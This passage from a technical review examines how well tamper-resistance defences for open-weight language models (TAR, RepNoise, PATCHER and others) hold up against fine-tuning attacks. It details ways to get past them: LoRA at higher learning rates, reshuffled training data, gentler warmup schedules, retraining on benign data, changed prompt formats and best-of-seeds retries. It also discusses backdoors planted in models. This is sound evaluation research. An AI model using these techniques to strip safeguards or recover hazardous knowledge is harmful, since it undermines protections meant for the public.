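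New data may be part of the reason, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. The refusal version had 100 rounds of training instead of 750, and it protected a behaviour rather than removing knowledge. Even before anyone fine-tuned it, adversarial prompts succeeded against it 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model.

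## Full fine-tuning compared with LoRA and other adapters

When Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR, they simulated only attacks that used full fine-tuning. An attacker with little hardware is more likely to choose LoRA, because it needs less memory. A defence that held only against full fine-tuning would not stop that attacker.

### TAR under LoRA

Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR showed "varying robustness" to parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They expect that later work could easily fix this, because adding a missed attack to those simulated during training had already helped TAR resist fine-tuning runs that combined harmless text and biology. Their expectation is reasonable, but they did not test it.

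TAR's average score is a poor measure of how serious this weakness is, because only two of the 26 runs used LoRA. If both had fully restored the model's biology accuracy, the average would have been only 3.5 points higher than if both had left it at the guessing level. All five test attacks in the refusal experiment used full fine-tuning, so that result is no evidence about LoRA.

Outside researchers have also attacked TAR with LoRA. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined the published TAR models with six fine-tuning configurations, one using LoRA. They found that small changes to a test could make a defence look far weaker, but the changes they single out are to shuffling, software, settings and prompts, not a switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant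 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, attacked TAR with both full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR did better than no safeguard, but the same attack could succeed from some initialisations and fail from others.

Full fine-tuning starts from the released weights, but LoRA also needs random starting values for its matrix A, which determine the directions the earliest updates can use. An attacker who gets an unlucky start can try again with new values, so one failed LoRA run is weak evidence that a defence resists LoRA.

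### LoRA attacks on PATCHER, Booster and Vaccine

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) allows a more direct comparison. It introduces PATCHER, a defence that simulates several hundred steps of full fine-tuning and trains the model to stay safe after them. The defence is therefore not trained against LoRA. The researchers compared PATCHER with Booster, Vaccine and ordinary safety training, which has no special protection against fine-tuning, but left TAR out of the LoRA tests.

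They used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model with about 1.5 billion weights. Their standard attack mixed 200 harmful examples from BeaverTails with 800 school mathematics problems. Another language model then graded the attacked model's answers to harmful requests from BeaverTails, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, a similar collection. An attack's success rate is the share of answers that received the top harmfulness score. The table shows success rates averaged over the three collections, and gives learning rates as multiples of the lowest one.

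| Attack success (%) | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, lowest rate | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 times | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 times | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| LoRA rank 32, lowest rate | 1.3 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| LoRA rank 32, 5 times | 67.5 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| LoRA rank 128, lowest rate | 8.9 | 51.0 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
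| LoRA rank 128, 5 times | 73.9 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 63.3 |

At the lowest rate, LoRA at rank 32 was too weak to test a defence. It succeeded only 1.3% of the time against ordinary safety training, so PATCHER's 0.7% and Booster's 0.4% are no evidence of resistance. A developer who ran only this test could have claimed that almost any safety-trained model withstands LoRA. Vaccine did much worse than ordinary safety training even in this test.

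At five times that rate, LoRA at rank 32 succeeded 61.0% of the time against PATCHER and 62.7% against Booster, a difference too small to rank them. The paper gives no spread for the LoRA results, but in its main full fine-tuning tests the standard deviation across five seeds reached 8.7 points on a single collection. PATCHER's slight lead came entirely from BeaverTails, where the attack succeeded 44.8% of the time against PATCHER and 58.5% against Booster. Booster did better on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. PATCHER's defence data also came from BeaverTails, so its lead may partly reflect familiar data. At rank 128, PATCHER did better than Booster on all three collections.

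The PATCHER paper attributes its defence's weaker results against LoRA to high learning rates rather than to LoRA itself. In the table, PATCHER beat ordinary training by 30 points under full fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, but under LoRA at the higher rate it led by only 6.5 points at rank 32 and 10.6 at rank 128. Its lead also shrank under full fine-tuning when only the learning rate increased. At five times the lowest rate, attack success against PATCHER was between 61.0% and 64.4% whichever method the attacker used. The paper suggests raising the learning rate in the simulated attacks.

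A fairer comparison of the two methods uses attacks that did similar damage to the ordinary model. Full fine-tuning at ten times the lowest learning rate succeeded against that model 70.2% of the time, and rank-128 LoRA at five times that rate succeeded 73.9% of the time. PATCHER beat ordinary training by 11.1 points under full fine-tuning and by 10.6 under LoRA. Under both attacks, Booster stayed within about half a point of ordinary training, and Vaccine was about seven points worse than ordinary training. In this pair of attacks, the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA made almost no difference to how much each defence helped.

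A repeat of the experiment would probably find less close agreement. Under full fine-tuning at five times the lowest rate, Vaccine was 11.6 points better than ordinary training, which fits neither of the matched attacks. Still, the results give little reason to think that PATCHER is especially weak against LoRA. It is weak against strong attacks, which can include LoRA attacks.

The choice of grader also affects the size of PATCHER's lead. When four other language models graded the answers after full fine-tuning at the lowest rate, PATCHER beat ordinary training by only 3.3 to 5.7 points. The 30-point lead under the main grader may therefore exaggerate how much protection there was to lose. The paper reports no such check for the LoRA attacks.

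### Resistance to attacks or slowness to learn?

A model may resist a LoRA attack because it learns little from any LoRA training. To test for this, the researchers measured accuracy on the school mathematics problems that made up most of the attack data.

| Mathematics accuracy after the attack (%) | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank 32, lowest rate | 16.0 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 16.6 |
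| LoRA rank 32, 5 times | 9.0 | 22.1 | 2.4 | 19.1 |
| LoRA rank 128, lowest rate | 16.0 | 27.1 | 4.3 | 20.0 |
| LoRA rank 128, 5 times | 10.4 | 25.4 | 3.6 | 23.0 |

The Vaccine model had the highest accuracy in mathematics and was the most harmful after every LoRA attack. The Booster model had the lowest accuracy and, at rank 32, was among the least harmful. Some of the differences between defences may therefore come from how readily each model learns through LoRA, whether the training data is harmful or not. If so, Booster would fail the optional trainability condition for the cheapest kind of fine-tuning, which would be a drawback for honest users.

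PATCHER does not fit this pattern. Its mathematics accuracy was at least as high as that of ordinary training in all four LoRA tests, so its lead at the higher rate does not seem to come from slow learning. The researchers do see a drawback, because PATCHER reached 29.6% after full fine-tuning but only 16.6% and 20.0% after LoRA at the same rate. They suggest that low-rank updates may be too weak to teach new tasks to a model trained to ignore small disturbances. However, the ordinary model reached only 16.0% in the same LoRA runs, so the simpler explanation is that every model except Vaccine learned little from LoRA at that rate.

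### Defences built against low-rank changes

A defence can also fail to transfer in the other direction, when the developer prepares for LoRA and the attacker uses full fine-tuning. The PATCHER paper argues that most earlier defences were designed mainly for parameter-efficient attacks and that nobody has comprehensively tested them against full fine-tuning.

PATCHER's own results support only part of this argument. The original Booster paper used LoRA both to build the defence and to attack it. In the PATCHER experiments, Booster gave no protection against full fine-tuning at the lowest rate, where attacks succeeded 54.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. But Booster did little better under LoRA once the attack was strong enough to be informative. It beat ordinary training by 4.8 points at rank 32 and was no better at rank 128. Because Booster barely worked against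 LoRA in these experiments, its failure against full fine-tuning cannot be attributed to the change of method.

This is also not a clean test of transfer from LoRA to full fine-tuning. The researchers rebuilt Booster and Vaccine for their own model and data, and tuned each defence's main settings. They do not specify whether they trained these two defences with LoRA or by changing all the weights. If they changed all the weights, their version of Booster differed from the original, which was trained with LoRA.

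AntiDote, which Sanyal, Ray and Mandal proposed in 2025, is the most explicit attempt to prepare for LoRA. As the PATCHER paper describes it, training alternates between two networks. One is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is a set of weights for another network, and it learns to produce harmful LoRA patches. The other is the language model, which learns to stay safe when the patches are applied. (An unrelated defence called Antidote removes weights after fine-tuning.)

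The hypernetwork may have an advantage over simulating a training run, because it can learn to produce patches that ordinary fine-tuning would take a long time to reach. But every patch is low-rank, and full fine-tuning can make changes that no such patch contains. Even perfect resistance to all patches of a given rank would therefore not imply resistance to full fine-tuning. The PATCHER experiments did not include AntiDote, so they do not show whether its protection extends to full fine-tuning.

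### Adapters, prompts and image generators

A safeguard may fail with LoRA even if it works with another parameter-efficient method. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clear example with Obliviate, a method for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the input. An attacker had planted the backdoor before an honest user fine-tuned the model, and Obliviate operated during that fine-tuning to remove it.

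The researchers tested two backdoors, POR and NeuBA, in RoBERTa-base, an older and much smaller language model. They fine-tuned it to classify film reviews or news stories, using either adapters in the original sense of small extra layers or LoRA. Without Obliviate, the triggers worked at least 99.7% of the time. With it, they worked this often:

| Trigger success with Obliviate (%) | Adapter layers | LoRA |
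|---|---|---|
| POR, film reviews | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| POR, news stories | 43.3 | 100.0 |
| NeuBA, film reviews | 14.2 | 79.1 |
| NeuBA, news stories | 5.7 | 41.4 |

Obliviate worked better with adapter layers than with LoRA in all four comparisons, and in one case it had no effect with LoRA. Accuracy on the ordinary task never fell by more than 4.3 points, so damage to the model does not explain the difference.

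This result is only an analogy for defences against unwanted fine-tuning, because an attacker with the weights would leave Obliviate out. But it is a reason not to treat all parameter-efficient methods as a single kind of attack. Testing a defence against adapter layers doesn't show whether it holds against LoRA, and the reverse may also be true.

Image generators can be adapted with a wider range of methods. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) proposes changing a text-to-image model before release so that it becomes a poor starting point for learning unwanted content, such as a particular artist's style or sexual images. The paper reports that this worked against LoRA, DreamBooth and textual inversion. Standard DreamBooth fine-tunes the model itself on a few pictures of a subject. Textual inversion leaves the model frozen and learns only a new "word" that stands for the subject.

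These three methods differ more than full fine-tuning and LoRA do, so success against all of them is encouraging evidence that this type of defence can help against several methods. Transfer is a stricter requirement, because a developer would have to prepare a model against one method, such as LoRA, and then attack that same model with another. Image generators also differ enough from language models that a good result on them would not show whether the defence works for chatbots.

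### Why the training method might matter

Some of the difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA is a matter of step size. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to a whole weight matrix W, and s for LoRA's scaling factor, so that

W = W₀ + sBA

In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the first step of full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero as well. Only B moves, by −ηsGAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The resulting change in W is

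ΔW = −ηs²GAᵀA

Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA multiplies the step by s²AᵀA. This changes both its size and its direction.

The size also differs under AdamW, the optimiser that most of these experiments used. AdamW's first step moves every trainable number by about η, however large or small its gradient. In full fine-tuning, each weight in W therefore moves by about η. Now take LoRA at rank 16 with s equal to 2, and suppose that the entries of A are typically about 1/64 in size. The change in each weight of W is twice the sum of 16 products, each about η/64 in size and with mixed signs. Such a sum is typically about √16 = 4 times as large as one of its terms, so each weight moves by about

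2 × 4 × η/64 = η/8

At the same nominal learning rate, the first LoRA step is about an eighth as large as the first full fine-tuning step, so matching the learning rates does not make the two attacks equally strong. The ratio depends on the settings and changes during training.

The PATCHER results support this explanation fairly well. At the lowest learning rate, full fine-tuning succeeded against the ordinary model 51.1% of the time and rank-32 LoRA only 1.3%. With a learning rate five times higher, LoRA succeeded 67.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that the weak LoRA attack had an unsuitable learning rate, although the researchers do not report how far the LoRA runs moved the weights. In TAR's tests, the LoRA attacks used the same two learning rates as most of the full fine-tuning attacks, so a thorough search of LoRA settings might have found stronger attacks.

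A failed LoRA attack can therefore reflect weaknesses in the attack more than resistance in the model. When Li and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that plants backdoors in AI agents, LoRA did not work well on models of one to four billion weights. They switched to full fine-tuning, and the backdoor then worked every time on all five models when half of the training examples contained it. The original attack had used variants of LoRA successfully on larger models. The experiment does not show whether LoRA failed because of the smaller models, the settings or the limits of low-rank updates.

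The change of direction is harder to test. The matrix AᵀA removes every part of the gradient outside the r input directions that the rows of A span.

A two-weight model shows how this could defeat a self-destruction defence such as SEAM. Suppose the gradient on harmful examples is (1, 3) and the gradient on ordinary examples is (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 3 = −2, so a step towards harmful behaviour that changes both weights makes the model worse at ordinary tasks, as the developer intended. If LoRA can change only the first weight, the product is 1, and the same attack improves the model at both. With thousands of directions and random starting values for A, the outcome would vary from layer to layer and from run to run. This might help to explain why the same attack on TAR succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others, but that is conjecture, as Zhang's finding does not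 identify the cause.

Backdoor experiments show that LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model differently. In one comparison in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), a planted backdoor still worked 79.4% of the time after full fine-tuning on an ordinary task and 99.8% after LoRA. Three methods that train only prompts gave nearly the same result as LoRA. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) also reports that backdoors typically still worked nearly 100% of the time after LoRA. LoRA seems to disturb existing behaviour less than full fine-tuning does when the training data doesn't target that behaviour.

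This could help or hinder an attacker. Refusals are also existing behaviour, but the attacker's data targets them directly, so the backdoor results do not imply that refusals would survive. If LoRA does leave unrelated abilities intact, it could be especially useful against a defence designed to ruin the model during harmful training. No experiment described here tested this.

Restricting the direction of LoRA updates is not enough to protect a model. SaLoRA, another method that works during fine-tuning, keeps the updates at right angles to directions identified as critical for safety. Li and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning on data in which about one example in twenty was harmful. The attacked Llama model answered 96% of harmful requests with standard LoRA and 84% with SaLoRA. For a Qwen model, the figures were 94% and 88%. Either the method misses many of the directions that matter for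 safety, or training can undo refusals without moving the model along them. Both possibilities are a problem for any defence that protects only a few chosen directions.

Some defences may also do well under LoRA because they keep the harmful gradient small, although AdamW largely cancels this advantage. Booster is designed to keep this gradient, G, small at the released weights. LoRA's first gradient for B is sGAᵀ, which will tend to be small when G is, so the protection should carry over. But AdamW divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so if a defence made every gradient ten times smaller, the steps would stay about the same size. Booster's results are consistent with this objection. With rank-128 LoRA at the lowest learning rate, where a slow start should have helped most, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against Booster and 8.9% against ordinary training.

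Of these explanations, only step size has much experimental support, and that support comes from one small model. To separate the effect of step size from that of direction, researchers would have to adjust each method's settings on an undefended model until the attacks did equal harm and moved the weights equally far, then use both on the defended model. Any difference in harm there would be better evidence that a defence depends on which weights the attacker trains.

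## Random seeds, learning rates and training software

Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR and found that changes much smaller than a switch of training method, such as putting the same training examples in a different order, could be enough to get past a defence.

They chose these two defences because both teams had defined a threat model and stated what would count as failure. They downloaded the teams' published models and, in keeping with those threat models, attacked them only by fine-tuning. The RepNoise model was a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained to push its activations on harmful text towards noise. The TAR model was the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct built to resist relearning hazardous biology. They left out TAR's refusal version because its reported benefit was small. They began with the original attacks, code and data, and ran each setting five times with different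 seeds.

### The same attacks in a different order

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise with code that presented the training examples in a fixed order. The attacked model always answered with its most probable next token, so every repeat of a test gave the same score. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published scores with this setup, then shuffled the examples and kept the model, settings, data and grader unchanged. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model did after the same attack.

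The published scores were accurate and fell within the range of the five runs, but each came from a single run, and the fixed order of examples hid how widely the scores vary. Reproducing such a score confirms that the software gives the same result twice, but doesn't show how the defence would do against an attacker whose examples were in a different order.

TAR gave similar results. Qi and colleagues reran three of its original attacks, all of which fully fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on the restricted biology text. The TAR team had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. These figures also fell within the range of the reruns, but the most successful of the five runs for each attack scored above 60%, restoring at least three-quarters of the original Llama model's lead over guessing.

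### Training software and schedules

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks using widely used training software from Hugging Face instead of each team's own code. The attacks on RepNoise became more consistent, and the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one.

An error in the original attack code probably explains part of the difference. Fine-tuning on questions and answers normally computes the loss only on the answers. The original code also computed it on the questions and on padding, the tokens added to make all examples in a batch the same length. Part of each update therefore trained the model to predict questions and padding. The undefended model became harmful even under this flawed attack, so RepNoise did offer some protection, but against a weaker attack than its developers had intended. The comparison of trainers is also imperfect, because the attacked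 models in the new setup sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token.

Another fault in the original RepNoise data was that about 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build and attack the defence. Qi and colleagues assembled 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, all from BeaverTails, with no overlap between them or with the defence's training data. Using the standard trainer, they again found no significant difference between the RepNoise model and the undefended one.

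The standard trainer also made the attacks on TAR more stable and more successful. In this case both versions computed the loss on the same parts of the text, so the difference presumably comes from less visible details of the software. An attacker is more likely to use a popular, well-tested trainer than a research team's own code, so tests that use only the team's code may make a defence look better than it is. Hossain and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that there was still no standard way to evaluate tamper resistance.

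Changing the learning-rate schedule had an even clearer effect. One of the original attacks on TAR raised the learning rate gradually at the start and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues raised it more gradually and then let it decline, which took almost no extra computation. The original attack sometimes failed, but their version restored most of the biology accuracy every time.

Many ordinary training runs use this kind of schedule, raising the learning rate gradually at the start and lowering it towards the end. But TAR's developers had barely prepared for it. All six of their simulated attacks started at the full learning rate, as did 23 of the 26 attacks in their revised tests.

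### Large early gradients

To understand why TAR resisted some of the original attacks, Qi and colleagues recorded the loss and gradient size during those attacks. In the first few steps, the gradients were extremely large and the loss rose sharply. They suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights, which damaged the model before it could learn anything. They therefore designed the gentler schedule to keep the first updates small. With it, most of the jump in the loss disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

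A model with a single weight x shows how a defence of this kind can depend on the learning rate. Suppose the attacker's loss is kx²/2, so that the best value for the attacker is x = 0 and a larger k means a steeper loss. The gradient is kx, and one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηk)xₜ

If ηk is 0.5, each step halves the distance to the attacker's goal. Suppose the defence makes the loss six times as steep, so that ηk is 3. Each step then multiplies the distance by −2, and after ten steps the weight is 1,024 times as far from the goal as when it started. The attack fails, but the defence has not moved the goal, so an attacker who divides the learning rate by six can again halve the distance with each step.

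In a real model the steepness varies from place to place, so an attacker may need small steps only until training leaves the steep region around the released weights.

Very large gradients alone would not make the attacks' first step very long. The attacks used AdamW, whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate however large the gradient is, as the previous section showed. It seems more likely that the loss around TAR's weights is so steep that even steps of ordinary length do damage, and that the large gradients reflect this steepness. Smaller first steps would help the attacker under either explanation, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

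Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, describe the effect differently. When they tracked one of their own attacks, the model's predictions stayed close to uniform over the whole vocabulary for about the first 200 steps. They take this as evidence that the entropy loss worked as intended. The two accounts are compatible, because unstable early training could drive the model into that state and keep it there.

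If this explanation is right, TAR's resistance depends on both the weights and the training settings, and the developer controls only the weights. The defence would still stop some people who try one run with an abrupt start and give up. It would do little against anyone who sees the loss jump and makes the start of training gentler, as people who train models routinely do.

### Recovering knowledge with permitted data

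To test whether TAR and RepNoise had removed the harmful information, Qi and colleagues trained the defended models on data that doesn't contain it. If the information were gone, this training should not bring it back.

They fine-tuned the TAR model only on biology-related text that its developers had classed as permitted. With the gentler schedule, this restored most of its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions, whichever training software they used. They also fine-tuned the RepNoise model on two sets of 100 harmless examples, one made up of ordinary instructions and answers and the other designed to teach the model an obedient persona. Both sets largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, using a similar amount of compute to the original attacks.

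TAR's developers used a language model to sort the biology text into restricted and permitted passages, and it may have labelled some restricted passages as permitted, which would weaken the TAR result. But with some settings and seeds, training on biology text also restored the TAR model's accuracy in chemistry and computer security. Biology passages can hardly teach computer security, so the model must have kept much of that knowledge.

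These results weaken the main reason for expecting removal defences to transfer across training methods, which was that an attacker would have to teach the model the missing information again. Honest users could also be affected. For example, a biologist who fine-tunes a model defended this way on permitted text could restore the hazardous knowledge without intending to or noticing.

### Prompt formats and side effects

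Qi and colleagues drew some hazardous knowledge out of TAR's first published version without fine-tuning it. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. On this test the model scored 24.0%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had either GPT-4o or human readers pick out the answer from the model's full response. Adding only the beginning-of-text token to the standard test raised accuracy to 39.8%.

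The TAR team traced this weakness to their retain data, which contained a lot of the biology that the defence was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which is the one used in the fine-tuning attacks described above. Its accuracy stayed between 24% and 29% in all four formats that Qi and colleagues scored by the probability of each answer letter, and its full responses revealed no hidden knowledge either.

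However, the second version was worse at answering harmless questions about biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 such questions, checked them by hand, and measured the fluency of the TAR models' answers using perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case the older GPT-2. Garbled text has high perplexity. The average was 3.8 for the original Llama model, 5.0 for the first TAR version and 16.4 for the second. The second version answered one of the questions, "What is microbiology?", with a string of unrelated word fragments.

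Qi and colleagues also tested both versions on a wider range of tasks than the TAR paper had, and both did much worse than the original model on most of them:

| Score before any attack (%) | Original Llama model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Reasoning problems | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
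| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Fully harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

These figures favour TAR, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the opening marker and kept the better result. The MMLU score fell by about ten points, while the school mathematics score fell almost to zero. This is probably because MMLU only requires the model to rank four letters, whereas the mathematics, reasoning and programming tests require it to write several coherent lines. A developer who checked general ability with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage.

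The last two rows measure how readily each model helps with harmful requests in general. SORRY-Bench contains about 450 such requests. Both TAR versions complied more often than the original model, perhaps because the training that protected the biology knowledge undid some of the earlier refusal training. A developer who tested only biology knowledge would therefore see the safety improvement but miss that the model complies more often with harmful requests in general.

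### The reply from TAR's developers

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples. They traced the discrepancy with their original results to a fault in the data-loading software, which had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the original tests measured resistance only to orders that had already occurred in the simulated attacks used to build TAR.

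After correcting the fault, they ran a 1,000-step attack five times with different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, then began to vary between runs. Their revised tests use 500-step attacks and average each result over three seeds. They report that resistance at this length was consistent across orders for nearly all the attacks. Average biology accuracy after an attack was 31.3% in the first version of the paper and 35.2% in the revision, but the two versions tested different models and slightly different lists of attacks. Their main claim is now resistance to hundreds of training steps, down from thousands.

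The correction is a good answer to the objection about seeds. TAR withstood new orders of examples for nearly eight times as many steps as the simulated attacks lasted, so it had not merely learned to resist particular orders. But an attacker can continue past 500 steps. The correction also doesn't address the gentler schedule, which neither team tested in a 500-step attack, so it is unclear whether TAR would hold even that long against it.

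### Why averages understate the risk

Someone who holds the weights can run the same attack several times and keep the most successful result. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding in each independent run, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. A developer who tests the attack once therefore has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, even though an attacker who tries five times will probably succeed.

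Five failed attacks are better evidence than one, but they don't rule out an attack that often works. An attack that worked 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty.

Averaging over seeds does not solve this problem. Suppose a failed run leaves a model at 27% on the biology questions, a successful run brings it to 62%, and 30% of runs succeed. The average score is then

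0.7 × 27 + 0.3 × 62 = 37.5

and a developer might reasonably describe that as strong resistance. But the best of five runs scores 56% on average, and the best of twenty almost always reaches 62%. As a developer adds seeds, the average settles ever more precisely on 37.5%, which is a score that no single run produces. An average is the right figure for estimating what will happen to a typical user who fine-tunes the model once. For an attacker who can retry, the highest score is more informative, along with the number of runs it took to get there.

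This assumes that the attacker can recognise a successful run. An attacker who wants to remove refusals can easily check by asking the model a few harmful questions. Checking is harder when the attacker wants hazardous knowledge, since a person who lacks the knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. The training loss can help somewhat, as it stayed high in TAR's failed runs and fell in the successful ones.

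The highest score can also mislead in the other direction if the measurement is noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) scored the same fine-tuned models five times on SORRY-Bench, sampling new answers each time, and the scores varied enough that they might affect a researcher's conclusions. The best of several runs may therefore have scored highest partly by luck. Scoring that run again with fresh answers would show how much of its score was due to chance in the test.

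Seeds also affect models without any special defence. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. The TAR model's results varied much more, from near chance in some runs to above 60% in others. The two measures are not directly comparable, but we would expect a wider spread if TAR works by making the start of training unstable.

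The developer's own seeds may matter too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data with different seeds often have different weaknesses to adversarial prompts. Qi and colleagues attacked only the models the two teams had published, so a model trained the same way with a different seed might be easier or harder to break.

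## Longer training and different amounts of data

Besides a training method, an attacker chooses how long to train and how many examples to use. Researchers usually fix both in advance, so a published result covers only one combination of training length and data. How well it applies to another combination depends on whether that one involves less or more training and data.

Write H(n) for the model's harmfulness after n steps of a run. An attacker can save copies along the way and keep the most harmful one, so the best result available by step N is

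B(N) = max H(n) over all n ≤ N

leaving out copies that have lost too much general ability. B never falls as N grows. If frequent measurements show that B stayed low for 1,000 steps, nobody would have succeeded by stopping the same run at step 300. But B could still rise by step 3,000. Even the smaller budget is only partly covered, because someone planning a 300-step run would have used a different learning-rate schedule.

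### Longer simulated attacks in TAR

Training a defence against longer simulated attacks may make it resist real attacks for longer. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by training versions of TAR against simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. They fine-tuned each version for 1,000 steps on held-out biology text and tracked the attacker's loss. In every version, the loss stayed on a plateau before falling. The plateau was higher and the fall came later in versions trained with longer simulations.

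The plateau also lasted far longer than the simulation. With 64-step simulations, it lasted about 500 steps, whatever the order of the examples. An undefended model's loss would have fallen much sooner. With LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, a similar attack took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which the hazardous knowledge returns.

A likely reason is that TAR penalises the model at several points along each simulated run, so a longer run extends the region of weights in which the attacker's loss is high. A real attack must then change the weights more to leave that region. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that developers can use more computing power to make a model more resistant, and they chose 64 steps as a compromise.

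However, TAR has to simulate far more attack steps than it can then withstand. Its 750 rounds of 64 steps make 48,000 simulated steps, which produced consistent resistance for about 500 steps. If resistance always lasted eight times as long as each simulation, withstanding 5,000 steps would take simulations of about 625 steps, or roughly 470,000 simulated steps over the same 750 rounds. The attacker would need only one run of a little over 5,000 steps. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds at such lengths, and the experiment measured the attacker's loss in only one kind of attack. The gentler schedule that Qi and colleagues used got past the 64-step version, so resisting one schedule for many steps doesn't guarantee resisting another for as long.

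### Six defences over three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens to a defence that works at first when the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Together, the defences cover every loss template except the removal of harmful information.

Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP were described earlier. VAA trains the model under small changes to its weights and focuses more on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. SAM-unlearning also trains under small weight changes, but to make the model forget. The researchers adapted it from removing biology knowledge to suppressing harmful answers. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this training will damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

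In each attack, the researchers fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, with no ordinary examples mixed in. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs, and ran the same attacks on each undefended model for comparison. At 21 points in every run, they asked the model 1,000 harmful BeaverTails questions that were not in the attack data and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT grader. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests, including MMLU.

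All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 would make little difference to an attacker, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence against the defences. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished three epochs with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so it hardly mattered whether the developer had defended the model or which defence it had used.

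### Reading a cost curve

Zloczower and colleagues present these results as cost curves, which plot harmfulness against the amount of training so far. A second curve shows general ability over the same run. They take the idea from a 2019 guide to testing machine-learning defences, in which Carlini and others recommend checking that doubling the number of steps doesn't make an attack more effective. Carlini and others also point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

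The horizontal distance between the defended and undefended curves measures how long the defence delays harm. If an undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.3 after 200 steps and a defended one after 600, the defence has tripled the training needed to reach that level. If both curves then level off at 0.5, the defence does not protect against someone willing to train for longer. If the defended curve is still well below the undefended one at the end of the plot, the protection has lasted for at least the number of steps shown.

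In most of the 72 runs, even the delay was small. Harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

The left side of these curves is a poor guide to how few steps an attack needs. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, which include 15 of the 21 measurements, and at step 33 it was about a tenth of its peak. An attacker planning a short run could raise it much sooner, so a 33-step attack might succeed against a model that looks safe after 33 steps here.

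Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on how much general ability the model loses. The attack on Vaccine with Llama-2 at the highest learning rate clearly succeeded, because harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537. The attack on CTRAP with Zephyr at the same learning rate is harder to judge. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, but general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a loss of about 13%. The attack therefore fails under the 10% limit that Hossain and colleagues used in their main results, but succeeds under their looser limit of 20%. A copy of the model saved earlier in training might have met both limits.

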